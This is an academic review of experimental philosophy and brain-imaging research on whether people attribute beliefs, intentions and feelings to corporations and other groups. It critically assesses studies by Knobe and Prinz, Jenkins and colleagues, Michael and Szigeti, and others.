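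Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, tried to remove the ambiguity by changing the verb. They asked some participants whether the agent experienced red or experienced pain, reasoning that philosophers use "experience" for phenomenal states. People were still willing to say that the robot experienced red but reluctant to say that it experienced pain, and Reuter reports that the averages for "experience red" and "see red" didn't differ significantly.

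The ambiguity of "experience" weakens this reply. Sytsma and Fischer found that the word mostly has other meanings in everyday use, so a participant could agree that Jimmy experienced red and mean only that he came across it. The new question shows that the result doesn't depend on the verb "see", but not that people had visual experience in mind.

Anthony Peressini explained the idea of an inner life directly to his participants before questioning them. He told them that there is something it is like to be a conscious human being and nothing it is like to be a thermostat or a bread machine. His results suggested that lay people do have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, disputes this, and Wyrwa explains that people can apply a distinction they have just learned even if they had never drawn it before. The study was supposed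 to test whether participants have the concept, but Peressini's method avoids the ambiguity only by teaching it to them.

### Whether people have the concept at all

Wyrwa thinks the question is still open, because none of the experiments tested whether lay people have the concept. He reviewed sixteen papers and found that none covered all the main kinds of phenomenal state: bodily sensations, emotions, perceptions, mental images and others such as thoughts and the sense of self. A study limited to seeing red and feeling pain can't isolate phenomenality, because both states are also automatic, for instance, and carry information that may matter for survival. He proposes that researchers test every kind of phenomenal state, along with mental states that philosophers regard as non-phenomenal, and see whether lay people sort them as philosophers do.

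Wyrwa's demand for a complete list is reasonable for anyone who wants to show that people have the concept, but it is too strict for Sytsma and Machery, who want to show that people lack it, or at least don't apply it as philosophers do. For that, one clear case in which people treat two phenomenal states differently would be enough. It is less certain that "seeing red" is a clear case, and Wyrwa's other criticism is stronger on this point. Researchers assumed that the phrase would make lay people think of visual experience because it makes philosophers think of it, but the experiments were meant to discover how lay people understand such phrases.

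Chalmers has suggested, as a compromise, that people may have a concept of felt pain, another of felt joy and so on, without a general concept that covers them all. These concepts would be enough for someone to deny that a company feels pain because they think nothing hurts it, but they would not support Knobe and Prinz's stronger claim that people withhold phenomenal consciousness as such from groups.

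Some indirect evidence also suggests that people treat subjective experience as special. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz, 2021) describes a study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo in which participants judged whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less they expected science to explain it. But according to Reuter, when Díaz asked about pain, 81% of his participants thought that brain activity fully explained it. People may find experience unusually hard to explain without considering it as deep a mystery as many philosophers do.

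Reuter is more hopeful than Sytsma that an implicit folk concept exists. He points out that people group seeing colours and hearing sounds with thinking, but tend to group dreaming and vivid imagining with feelings such as pain. The experience is easier to notice when dreaming of a red box than when looking at one, because the dreamer has no actual box to attend to. Lay people might therefore recognise colour experiences as felt states when something turns their attention inward, whereas the question about Jimmy and the box turns it outward.

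The same idea could account for Arico's result. "McDonald's is feeling upset" focuses the reader on the company's state of mind, but adding "about the court's recent ruling" directs attention to the court and to what McDonald's may do next. If that is why the context helped, it should stop helping when the sentence also draws attention to an inner feeling. For example, "McDonald's felt a knot of dread when it read the ruling" still sounds absurd, even though it mentions the ruling.

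## Whether such sentences are about the group or its members

A participant who finds "McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" natural may be thinking of the chain's lawyers. In that case the rating is evidence about how people see lawyers. Arico compared different wordings and left this possibility open, as Knobe and Prinz had.

### One sentence and three ways for it to be true

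Consider the sentence "The company is worried about the lawsuit."

Read literally, "The company is worried about the lawsuit" is true if and only if the company itself is worried, whether or not anyone who works there is. If worry is a judgment together with a tendency to act on it, the company is worried when it treats the lawsuit as a threat, for instance by setting money aside and delaying a merger. If worry is essentially a feeling, the company must also feel it.

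On the summative reading, the sentence is true if and only if all or most of the company's members are worried about the lawsuit, whatever the company has done about it.

On the metonymic reading of "The company is worried about the lawsuit", the company's name stands for particular people, perhaps the chief executive and the head of the legal department. The sentence is true if and only if those people are worried, so it can be true even if the rest of the staff have never heard of the lawsuit.

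In ordinary life the readings often agree, because worried executives set money aside and alarm their staff. They come apart in cases like these:

| Situation | Literal | Summative | Metonymic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and the head lawyer lose sleep over the lawsuit, but they have told nobody and the company has done nothing | Doubtful | False | True |
| The staff fear for their jobs, but the executives know that the insurer will pay and carry on as before | Doubtful | True | False |
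| A risk procedure sets money aside and halts a merger, and the people who carry out its steps feel no worry | True if worry is a matter of judging and acting, false if it must be felt | False | False |

Some authors call any reading "distributive" if it takes the sentence to be about people rather than the company. That can include both the summative and the metonymic reading, so a finding that people read these sentences distributively may not show whether they are thinking of most of the members or only a few.

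Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, thinks the ambiguity goes further. In "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil," he naturally takes "Russia" to mean the Russian population. But if a historian writes that at the start of the Brest-Litovsk negotiations in 1917, Russia believed Germany would demand less than it did, he takes "Russia" to mean a team of diplomats. Pettigrew treats both as metonymy, in which the name picks out a set of people and the sentence summarises what they believe. On his account, the summative and metonymic readings differ mainly in how many people the name picks out.

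With other metonyms, the rest of the sentence usually shows what is meant. If workmen are digging up the pavement in Downing Street, hearers know that "Downing Street" means the street and not the British government. "Believes" doesn't narrow the options in this way, since a population, a cabinet and a delegation can all have beliefs, so hearers have to rely on what they know about the case. For example, knowing that the imperial family mostly thought well of Rasputin helps hearers see that the sentence about him isn't about the family. Speakers can also differ over how many of the people they mean must hold the belief. Pettigrew concludes that such sentences often mislead hearers even when the speaker is honest and the sentence is true as the speaker meant it, and that we should stop using them.

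Pettigrew relies on his own sense of which readings are natural, not on survey data, and it is hard to imagine anyone following his advice to give up such sentences. But his point about background knowledge raises a difficulty for the experiments on Acme Corporation. Participants knew only that Acme was a company, so they had little to help them choose a reading. Different participants may have chosen different readings, and an average rating would not show this.

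### "It" or "they"

Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, tried to find out whether people take such sentences to be about the group or its members. They challenged what they call the discontinuity view, which holds that people see a deep divide between intentional and phenomenal states, and will attribute thoughts but not feelings to things that lack the right kind of body, such as corporations, robots and disembodied souls.

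Phelan and colleagues used a task in which people replace a group's name with a pronoun. Someone who thinks of Acme as a single thing should choose "it", and someone who thinks of the people at Acme should choose "they". People preferred the plural pronoun when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and it made no difference whether the state was intentional or phenomenal. The researchers concluded that people generally take such sentences to attribute mental states to various members of the group.

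If they are right, both halves of the asymmetry lose their significance. "Acme intends to release a new product" would be about Acme's employees or managers, so people who accept it would not be attributing a thought to something without a body. Acme's lack of a body also would not explain why people reject "Acme is feeling excruciating pain," because that sentence would be about the employees, who have bodies.

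A defender of the summative reading would still have to explain why Knobe and Prinz's participants found sentences about Acme's plans and beliefs far more natural than sentences about its feelings. They could point out that colleagues easily come to share a plan, because managers announce it, but are rarely all in excruciating pain at once. The same idea would account for Arico's finding that adding a context made sentences about groups sound more natural but had no such effect on sentences about individuals. "After they won the Super Bowl" gives a reason why all the Giants would feel proud at once, which isn't needed when the sentence is about one person. The idea works less well for joy. A workforce can easily be joyful, on the day of a bonus for instance, yet participants rated the sentence about Acme's "great joy" below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because they weren't told of any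 such occasion.

Pronouns also reveal less about meaning than the argument requires. After saying "The neighbours carried the piano upstairs", any speaker would refer to the neighbours as "they", although no neighbour carried the piano alone. The plural shows that the speaker has several people in mind, but not that the speaker attributes the same thing to each of them. "They intend to release a new product" could likewise attribute an intention to Acme's people together rather than to each of them.

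English also uses "it" for tables and rocks, so a person who thought of Acme as having a mind might avoid the word. English has no other singular pronoun for a thinking thing that is neither male nor female. People might therefore prefer "they" with mental states because they attribute those states to the company itself, which is the opposite of what Phelan and colleagues took the preference to mean. Researchers could check this in French, which uses "elle" for both a woman and a company ("une entreprise"). If French speakers still switched to the plural for mental states, that would be much better evidence for a distributive reading.

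### When the members and the group come apart

Researchers can also test whether a sentence is about a group or its members by describing a group whose members lack a mental state and asking people whether the group has it. Jenkins and colleagues did this in four of the eight stories in their space shuttle experiment. In the other four, every member had a state that the group need not have.

One experiment describes an organisation that fights the death penalty. Its members all happen to be interested in American history before the Civil War, so they found a separate group with exactly the same members, the Shady Grove Antebellum Historical Society. Every member of the society therefore wants to fight the death penalty. If "the society wants to fight the death penalty" just means that its members do, participants should accept the sentence.

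In another story, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical music, others want classical and strongly dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. As with the shuttle, some participants judged whether the association itself prefers classic rock to every other type of music, and the rest judged whether its members do.

The numbers refer to all four stories of each type, from the 114 participants who completed the questionnaire:

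| Type of story | Examples | Result | Share of variance explained by the question asked (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member has the state | The historical society | Less agreement for "group" than for "any member" or "each member" (both p < 0.001) | 0.42 |
| No single member need have the state | The space shuttle, classic rock | More agreement for "group" than for "any member" or "each member" (both p < 0.001) | 0.62 |

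These effects are large. In the shuttle and music stories, which question participants received accounted for well over half of the variation in their answers.

The historical society case is weaker evidence than the shuttle case. Jenkins and colleagues mention earlier research finding that people tend to agree with the sentence "The Sigma Chi fraternity got drunk" if each member got drunk in his role as a member. Members of the historical society don't oppose the death penalty in their role as members, so a defender of the summative reading can say that "the society wants" was always short for "its members, as members, want". This reply doesn't work for the shuttle, because participants said that the organisation knows how to build one even though nobody in it knows how, in any role.

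The low ratings for "any member" also count against the metonymic reading. If "the organisation" stood for the chief engineer, participants should have agreed that at least one member knows how to build the shuttle.

Such sentences can still be read as being about the members if the members can know something jointly. The shuttle's builders know between them how to build it, just as the neighbours carried the piano together. The story about classic rock is harder to read this way, since "between them, the members prefer classic rock" is barely English. But "prefers" may mean little more than "chose" there, and a committee's choice is a recorded fact. Jenkins and colleagues conclude only that people can attribute "a property of some sort" to the group itself, and they used brain imaging to ask whether people think about that property as they think about a person's mental states.

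### Blaming a board whose members objected

Michael and Szigeti (2018) approached the question through blame in *The Group Knobe Effect*. They built on Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Some participants read a story in which researchers at a company propose a new programme that will raise profits and harm the environment. The board replies that it doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

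On a scale from 0 to 8, agreement that the board had intentionally harmed the environment averaged 7.48, while agreement that it had intentionally helped averaged about 1.3. A second sample gave the board an average of 7.23 for blame in the harmful case and 3.45 for praise in the helpful one.

People therefore judge boards much as they judge individuals, but this could be because they are judging the individual directors. The board in this story also called itself "we", which might have encouraged participants to think of the directors. In their next experiment, with 102 new participants, Michael and Szigeti removed the quotation and added that every director had personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but that the board had decided to implement it. Ratings of intentional harm still averaged 6.94, compared with 3.81 for intentional help, and about three quarters of those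 who read about the harm agreed that the board had caused it intentionally.

A sceptic could object that some directors must have voted for the programme in spite of their private opinions. The largest experiment, with 411 participants, tried to close this gap. It named the three directors, Benson, Franklin and Sorel, and explained that the board's decision-making protocol left their personal views no opportunity to influence the result. In half of the stories the directors opposed the programme and in the other half they supported it. Participants then judged both the board and the directors. The averages below combine the harmful and the helpful versions:

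| | Directors opposed | Directors supported |
|---|---|---|
| The board acted intentionally | 5.61 | 6.00 |
| The directors acted intentionally | 5.08 | 6.01 |
| The board deserves blame or praise | 6.22 | 6.19 |
| The directors deserve blame or praise | 5.22 | 5.92 |

The directors' opposition reduced the blame or praise that participants gave them by 0.70 points (p < 0.01), but changed what participants gave the board by only 0.03 points (p = 0.77). This is the best evidence in the paper that people don't work out the board's responsibility by adding up the directors'. Michael and Szigeti report no direct test of whether the two changes differ, but the contrast is clear enough.

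The results for intention are less clear. The directors' opposition lowered the board's average as well, slightly but significantly (p = 0.044). Participants also gave the directors 5.08 for acting intentionally, above the midpoint, although these directors had fought the programme and had no influence on the decision. Unlike the shuttle story, which provides group knowledge that no member has, this story doesn't provide a group intention that no member shares, because many participants evidently didn't accept it as written.

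Michael and Szigeti also found that judgments of the board still differed between harm and help when they controlled for judgments of the directors, but the difference was much smaller. Partial η², a standard measure of effect size, fell from 0.186 to 0.042 for intention and from 0.246 to 0.108 for blame and praise. Much of what influenced participants' answers about the board therefore also influenced their answers about the directors. Participants may have judged the board by its directors, or their dislike of the harm may have raised all their ratings.

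A last experiment, with 206 participants, used a story with no people in it. ACME Inc. starts a profitable programme that is in line with its policies and harms the environment. Ratings averaged 6.79 for intentional harm and 7.05 for blame. Michael and Szigeti think this experiment does much to answer their critics, since other research indicates that people tend to see corporations as single things. But readers could still imagine executives and blame them under the company's name. The experiment with Benson, Franklin and Sorel is more convincing, because participants at least answered separate questions about the board and the directors.

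Even there, it is uncertain how much people's use of "intentionally" shows about the mental states they attribute to a board. Their answers shift by several points when "help" replaces "harm", so whatever explains Knobe's effect, the answers don't reflect only what people think the board wanted and believed. We learn more from these experiments about whom people hold responsible than about whom they credit with a mental state.

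### Beliefs that no member holds

Philosophers who write about group minds disagree about cases with the same structure as the shuttle case. Pettigrew describes a factory where 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. The first tester becomes convinced that the batch passed every test except the first, the second that it passed every test except the second, and so on. No tester believes that the batch is safe. Yet for each test, 99 testers believe the batch passed it, and Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe.

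None of the members holds this group belief, but anyone can calculate it from the members' other beliefs. Pettigrew therefore classes it as a summary of the members' views, one that combines their evidence rather than their conclusions. His example shows that the shuttle story establishes little on its own. Participants who said that the organisation knows how to build a shuttle rejected the simple summative reading, but they might still have been adding together what each member knows.

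Christian List and Philip Pettit draw a bolder conclusion from such cases. They hold that some groups really are agents, and that calling them agents is neither a metaphor nor a useful fiction. Their argument is easiest to see in a small group. Suppose three directors must judge whether a lawsuit is a serious threat, and they agree that it is one only if the firm is liable, the damages would be large and the insurer won't pay:

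| | Firm liable? | Large damages? | Insurer won't pay? | Serious threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brand | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board voted directly on whether the lawsuit is a serious threat, it would unanimously decide that it is not. But if its rules require it to vote on the three reasons and follow the result, it will treat the lawsuit as a serious threat and set money aside, although no director thinks it should. An outsider would predict this correctly by assuming that the board considers the lawsuit a threat, but would get it wrong by relying only on the directors' opinions of the lawsuit. List and Pettit consider this predictive success a good reason to think the board's attitude is real.

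In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) challenges this defence. In related work, he objects that List and Pettit underestimate how members behave strategically towards one another. Suppose Brand doesn't want to tie up the money. He can vote that the firm isn't liable, whatever he thinks. With Ames already voting the same way, liability fails by two votes to one and the board finds no threat. To predict that outcome we need to know what Brand wants, and crediting the board with a mind of its own doesn't help. A realist can answer that once the vote is in, the accountants act on the board's conclusion and not on Brand's motives, so the board's attitude still explains what happens next. How often this answer succeeds probably depends on how far a group's members can manipulate its procedures.

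Kirk Ludwig denies that corporations have minds. He argues that only individual people act. In his view, a company never does anything directly, as a person does when moving a hand, and what we call its actions consist entirely of things people do. He accepts that we can sensibly talk about what a company does or thinks, as long as we treat this as a manner of speaking. He could describe the board's worry about the lawsuit entirely in terms of three people voting and some accountants following a rule.

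What ordinary people say neither proves nor refutes any of these positions. Michael and Szigeti admit that people may be wrong about groups, but add that anyone who denies group agency then has to explain why the mistake is so common. Ludwig may not need such an explanation, because people who are speaking loosely aren't making a mistake. Blame doesn't settle the matter either. Moen allows that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do, but doubts that it helps to think of them as agents.

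The experiments cannot show whether a participant is a realist or shares Ludwig's view. A participant who says that the organisation knows how to build a shuttle is talking about the organisation, not any one engineer. But that person might seriously believe that the organisation knows something, or might say so in the way people say that a clock has a mind of its own. Jenkins and colleagues' first experiment bears only on whom such sentences are about, not on how seriously speakers mean them.

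### A feeling that no member has

Phelan and colleagues say that people generally have the members in mind, while Jenkins and colleagues say that people sometimes have the group itself in mind. Both can be right. Someone who reads "Acme is worried" without context has no reason to separate Acme from its staff and may think of the staff. Someone who has just learned that no single engineer can build a shuttle attributes the knowledge to the organisation instead. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* is consistent with this, as it reports that people who see more mind in a group see less in its members. The shuttle and classic rock examples do rule out the stronger claim that such sentences are always shorthand for a state that the members share.

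They rule it out only for thoughts, however:

| Study | States | Did the members lack the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan and colleagues, pronoun task | Intentional and phenomenal | The task asks whom a sentence is about, not whether it is true of a group whose members lack the state |
| Jenkins and colleagues | Wanting, knowing and preferring, in the stories they describe | Yes, in four of the eight stories |
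| Michael and Szigeti | Acting intentionally, with blame and praise | The directors opposed the decision, but participants still attributed some intention to them |

None of these experiments tested whether people think a group can have a feeling that no member has. The good evidence for literal readings is therefore about states like wanting and knowing, whereas the claimed asymmetry is between those states and feelings. Participants could be judging Acme itself when they accept that it intends something, and Acme's staff when they reject the idea that it is in pain. The two ratings would then be about different things, a company and its staff. The pronoun results are evidence against this, because people chose the plural equally for both kinds of state, but they are too indirect to rule it out.

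Researchers could test it with the method Jenkins and colleagues used for the shuttle. They could describe a mining company that lost forty miners in an accident seventy years ago. Everyone who worked there at the time has died, and nobody there now knows or cares about the accident. But rules the company adopted afterwards still make it close the mine on the anniversary, pay the miners' families and turn down any project that would repeat the old mistake. The researchers would ask some participants whether the company regrets the accident, and others whether it feels sorrow about it. They would ask further groups the same questions about the company's members, to check that people think none of them regrets it.

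If participants said that the company regrets the accident but feels no sorrow, the asymmetry would hold for the company itself. If they accepted both, people would think a group can have feelings even when none of its members do, which would count against the asymmetry. If they rejected both, that would suggest that Knobe and Prinz's participants were thinking of somebody at Acme who regretted the decision when they accepted "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision".

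## What brain imaging shows about thinking of groups

People will say that an organisation knows how to build a space shuttle even when none of its members does. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Adrianna Jenkins explains that people who say this might be attributing something other than a mental state to the organisation, or might be thinking about it in a different way from how they think about a person. She and her colleagues used brain imaging to investigate because some regions are reliably more active when people think about someone's beliefs.

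### The regions and the scanner

Psychologists use the term "mentalizing" for working out what someone else is thinking, wanting or feeling. They link it mainly to three brain regions: the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the temporo-parietal junction (above and behind each ear) and the precuneus (near the midline towards the back of the head). According to *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Schurz and colleagues pooled 73 imaging studies with 1,241 participants and six kinds of task, from following a story about a false belief to playing a strategic game. The medial prefrontal cortex and both temporo-parietal junctions were active in all six kinds of task.

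The right temporo-parietal junction seems to be the region most closely tied to thinking about beliefs. Saxe and Powell (2006) compared stories about people's thoughts with stories about their appearance and bodily sensations, such as one in which Sheila has skipped breakfast and gets off a train with her stomach rumbling. Jenkins and colleagues summarise this research as showing that the region responds strongly to stories about beliefs but only weakly to stories about hunger or tiredness, though those also describe somebody's inner life.

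Functional MRI tracks nerve cell activity indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes lag a few seconds behind the activity. The strength of the signal means little on its own, so researchers compare it between conditions, such as reading about a person's belief and reading about farm statistics.

### Reading about United Food Corp.

Jenkins and colleagues scanned nineteen people aged 19 to 25. In the first task, participants read 180 short statements and did nothing else. Each statement came in three versions, of which any one participant saw only one:

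- **Person:** "George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down."
- **Company:** "United Food Corp. was sure that rutabaga production was going down."
- **Control:** "the statistics showed that rutabaga production was consistently going down."

The researchers located the mentalizing regions in each participant separately, using other stories about individuals' beliefs. They found the right temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus in everyone, and the medial prefrontal cortex in 17 of the 19. They then measured the average activity in each region while participants read the statements:

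| Region | Person above control (*d*) | Company above control (*d*) | Person against company (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Right temporo-parietal junction | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Precuneus | 1.41 | 1.49 | 0.15 |

Here *d* is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants. All three regions were more active for both the person and the company than for the control statements, and by almost the same amount. A whole-brain search found differences between the person and the company, for example in parts of the frontal and visual cortex, but none in areas usually associated with social thinking.

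Words such as "thinks" and "wants" appeared only in the statements about people and companies, so they might have caused the extra activity. The second task avoided such words. Participants read, for example, that some asparagus might be contaminated, and predicted whether George Hailwood, or United Food Corp., would recall all of it or cover up the incident. Again, none of the three regions responded differently to the person and the company.

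This second result is weaker than it looks. The task had no control questions, so the researchers could compare activity only with rest. The signal rose by about 0.2% in the medial prefrontal cortex and somewhat more in the precuneus, but it didn't rise in the right temporo-parietal junction for either the person (−0.004%) or the company (−0.019%). People may think about other people while they rest, which would hide some mentalizing during the task. But participants may also have predicted what Hailwood would do without thinking about his beliefs, in which case matching activity for the company is little evidence of whether they credited it with beliefs.

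### Equal averages and different patterns

The Yale Daily News reported that the scans had shown "identical patterns of activation". Jenkins and colleagues had compared the amount of activity, both averaged over each region and voxel by voxel across the brain, but they hadn't tested whether its pattern within a region differed. Two conditions can have the same average while the activity is distributed differently, and a voxel-by-voxel search can miss this if the pattern varies from one participant to the next. Suppose a region had only four voxels:

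| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about a group | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thinking about an individual | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Comparing the averages would show no difference here, but a researcher who saw the four values could tell at once which task the participant was doing.

A year earlier, Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues had compared patterns of neural response as well as average responses in *Common Brain Regions with Distinct Patterns of Neural Responses during Mentalizing* (2013). Their participants looked at 80 photographs of groups of between 3 and 180 people. A blue border surrounded either the whole photograph or one person in it. For the mental question, participants rated how much the group would enjoy a long car ride together, or how much the person would enjoy it alone. For the physical question, they rated how well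 the group would stay afloat in a life raft, or how well the person would stay afloat in inflatable armbands.

In the first experiment, with 25 people, the mentalizing regions were more active for the mental question than for the physical one, and about equally so for groups and individuals. The lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded slightly more to groups, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.08). Contreras and colleagues found the similarity between groups and individuals puzzling, partly because of the asymmetry Knobe and Prinz had reported.

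They therefore scanned another 14 people and compared patterns in four steps:

1. For groups and for individuals, they subtracted the activity during the physical question from the activity during the mental question, separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered runs of the task.
2. They took a small sphere of brain tissue, about 250 voxels, and recorded the pattern of these differences within it.
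3. They correlated the odd-run pattern for groups with the even-run pattern for groups, and did the same for individuals. They also correlated patterns for groups with patterns for individuals.
4. They repeated this across the whole brain, looking for places where patterns of the same kind resembled each other more than patterns of different kinds did.

Patterns of activity differed between thinking about groups and thinking about individuals in the upper medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and neighbouring cortex, the left temporo-parietal junction and the left anterior temporal lobe. Average activity in these regions didn't differ reliably between the two. When the researchers instead sorted the photographs into two arbitrary sets, the patterns in these regions didn't distinguish the sets, so they don't just reflect which photographs people were looking at.

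The patterns might still reflect the wording of the questions or what participants pictured. Participants judged a ride "together" for groups and "alone" for individuals, and picturing a life raft differs from picturing a pair of armbands. Because the analysis subtracts one question from the other, either difference could have altered the patterns. The experiment is good evidence that the two tasks produce different responses somewhere in these regions, but weaker evidence that the brain represents a group's mind differently from a person's.

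### From equal activity to a shared process

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that people use similar processes to understand companies and individuals. Part of their evidence is that they found no difference between the two, but with nineteen participants they could easily have missed one. By a standard calculation, a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if *d* is about 0.7 or more. The difference between a person and the farm statistics was only 0.57 in two of the three regions. The study would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing a true difference of that size between a person and a company.

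For the right temporo-parietal junction, the estimated difference is nevertheless close to zero, with a margin of error of about half a standard deviation. That rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one. Contreras and colleagues also found similar averages with other participants and another task, which makes a large difference even less likely.

Even exactly equal activity wouldn't establish that people were mentalizing in both cases. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, depends on how often the region is active without that process. Suppose a region responds in 90% of tasks that involve mentalizing and in 40% of tasks that don't. If we start with even odds that a new task involves mentalizing, seeing the region respond raises the probability to

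0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

If the region responded in only 10% of the other tasks, the probability would be 0.9. These figures are invented, but mentalizing regions do seem to respond during other tasks. Andrews-Hanna, Saxe and Yarkoni (2014) note that the brain's "default network", which overlaps heavily with these regions, becomes active when people recall their own past or imagine their future. Someone predicting what a company will do about contaminated asparagus is also imagining future events, and could do so without attributing a mind to the company.

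The reading task is less open to this objection, because the right temporo-parietal junction is more selective and didn't respond as strongly to the statistics. But the control statements, unlike the others, both ascribed no belief and had no person or company as their subject. Statements such as "United Food Corp. was in debt" would have kept the company and removed only the belief. Contreras and colleagues handled this better by asking a mental and a physical question about the same groups.

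People probably use some of the same processes to think about groups and individuals. The differing patterns of brain activity are compatible with this, because people may apply the same process to different material, just as they use the same arithmetic to add up a household's bills and a company's.

### Whose mind the readers were thinking of

Even if participants were mentalizing when they read that United Food Corp. was sure about the rutabagas, they could have been thinking about the minds of its executives. On that metonymic reading, the sentence should activate the same brain regions as sentences about a person such as George Hailwood. The imaging result is therefore what someone who rejects the literal reading would predict.

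Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been thinking of a company's members. They consider this less likely because the statements about companies mentioned no individuals, and because people in their survey had distinguished a group's mental states from its members'. But the survey used stories in which a group and its members had different mental states, whereas nothing in the statement about rutabagas suggests that United Food Corp. and its staff disagree. The researchers could have tested whether participants were thinking of members by using stories like the one about the space shuttle during the scans.

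Contreras and colleagues offer a different argument. If people answered the question about a group by picking out one typical member, the patterns for groups and individuals should have been the same, and they weren't. This counts against the idea that participants thought of a single typical member, but they could have thought about several members at once. That would be natural when judging whether a dozen people in a photograph would enjoy being shut in a car together.

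Activity in these regions does not show that people believe what they are reading. Participants in the reading task never said whether they agreed with the statements, and people have to understand a sentence before they can reject it or take it as a figure of speech. Other researchers have found the same regions active when people watch simple shapes move as if on purpose, though few of those viewers can have believed that the shapes had intentions. Contreras and colleagues write that people "know that groups do not have minds", and see no conflict between this and their results.

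### Beliefs and feelings

To test the asymmetry, an imaging study would have to include both thoughts and feelings. Jenkins and colleagues mostly describe their statements in terms of thinking, believing and wanting, and they report no separate results for feelings. The right temporo-parietal junction is also poorly suited to testing feelings, because it responds only weakly to a person's hunger. A weak response to "the company is in pain" therefore wouldn't show that readers treat a company's pain differently from a person's. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* notes that many mentalizing tasks require people to understand what someone believes without considering what that person feels.

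Enjoying a car ride, by contrast, is plausibly a felt state, and participants in the study by Contreras and colleagues had no apparent difficulty judging whether groups would enjoy one. But the groups were people in photographs, with faces and bodies, not organisations such as Acme Corporation. The researchers also didn't ask about groups' beliefs, so the study can't show whether people think differently about a group's feelings and its thoughts.

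Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman (2015), in *Are corporations people too?*, used companies and measured emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?*, they scanned 42 people who read about a company or a person doing something good (such as giving to charity), bad (such as cheating on taxes) or neutral (such as buying a printer). For comparison, they also used descriptions of objects, which Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015) describes as Wikipedia text about randomly chosen nouns. Brain activity was very similar for companies and people, including in the mentalizing regions, and the researchers concluded that the brain represents corporations as "social beings rather than inanimate objects".

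The comparison with objects is a weak test, because an encyclopaedia entry describes nobody doing anything, whereas a reader can hardly picture a company cheating on its taxes without picturing people who cheat. Participants also reported their own emotions, choosing the word that best described their reaction to each story. Bad acts by companies provoked stronger negative emotions than bad acts by people, and good acts by people provoked stronger positive ones. Brain activity during the neutral stories about companies looked more like the response to bad acts than to good ones. Readers may well be biased against companies, but people can be angry with a company whether or not they think it feels anything.

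In a direct test, participants would read sentences saying that a person or a company believes something, is in pain or is full of dread. If brain regions that respond to other people's feelings responded less to the company's pain than to the person's, while the response to beliefs was the same for both, that would be the first sign of the asymmetry in the brain. Participants would also have to say whether they accepted each sentence, because a reader might vividly imagine pain while deciding that a company can't feel it.

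## Why people might deny feelings to groups

Many people seem to reject a company's joy or pain outright, and researchers have proposed several reasons. A company has no living body and can't smile, wince or cry. It has no eyes and doesn't move about as an animal does. People also have little practical reason to wonder how it feels. Some dispute that there is anything to explain, because if "Acme" only means the people at Acme, as on the summative reading, nobody is denying feelings to a group. Arico's context effect also accounts for some of the low ratings.

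Companies differ from people in all of these ways at once, so researchers have also asked about things that differ in only some of them, such as magic furniture, robots and insects.

### The wrong kind of body

Knobe and Prinz propose that people consider what a thing is made of when they judge whether it feels, but not when they judge whether it has beliefs or intentions. If so, people could attribute the same beliefs but different feelings to two things that behave identically, which they would never do if they judged by behaviour alone.

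People might deny feelings to groups because groups lack anything like a human body, or because groups consist of other agents, as a company consists of people. Knobe and Prinz tested these explanations with a story about a sorceress who gives a chair a mind. The chair thinks, makes plans, asks for things and complains when people don't carry out its requests accurately. When asked "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?", participants' answers averaged 5.6 out of 7. Answers to the same question about Acme Corporation averaged 1.8. Since a chair is nothing like a human body, Knobe and Prinz took the result to support the idea that people rule out feelings in agents made of other agents.

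A gap of 3.8 points is very large, but the chair and the company differ in more than their makeup. In the story, the chair has a mind and complains, as unhappy people do. Sytsma and Machery point out that the chair is an individual that responds as an individual does. Participants probably assumed that it could act happy or sad, and had no reason to assume this of Acme. The magic may also have led them to think that ordinary rules about bodies did not apply.

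The obvious control is an enchanted company. Knobe and Prinz thought of this and mentioned that Arico and Nichols were designing such a study, but they had no data. In this control, the sorceress would give Acme a mind, and it would begin to complain in its own voice. Acme's rating should stay near 1.8 if people have a rule against agents made of other agents, but rise towards the enchanted chair's rating if they judge by behaviour.

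God is a difficult case for the rule that people deny feelings to things made up of other agents. God isn't made up of other agents, yet people rated God low on experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues. Knobe's article in Scientific American presents this as a result about a being with no body. People may therefore deny feelings to things without bodies, as well as to things whose bodies are made up of agents. But they may also rate God low on pain and fear because they can't imagine anything that could hurt or threaten God.

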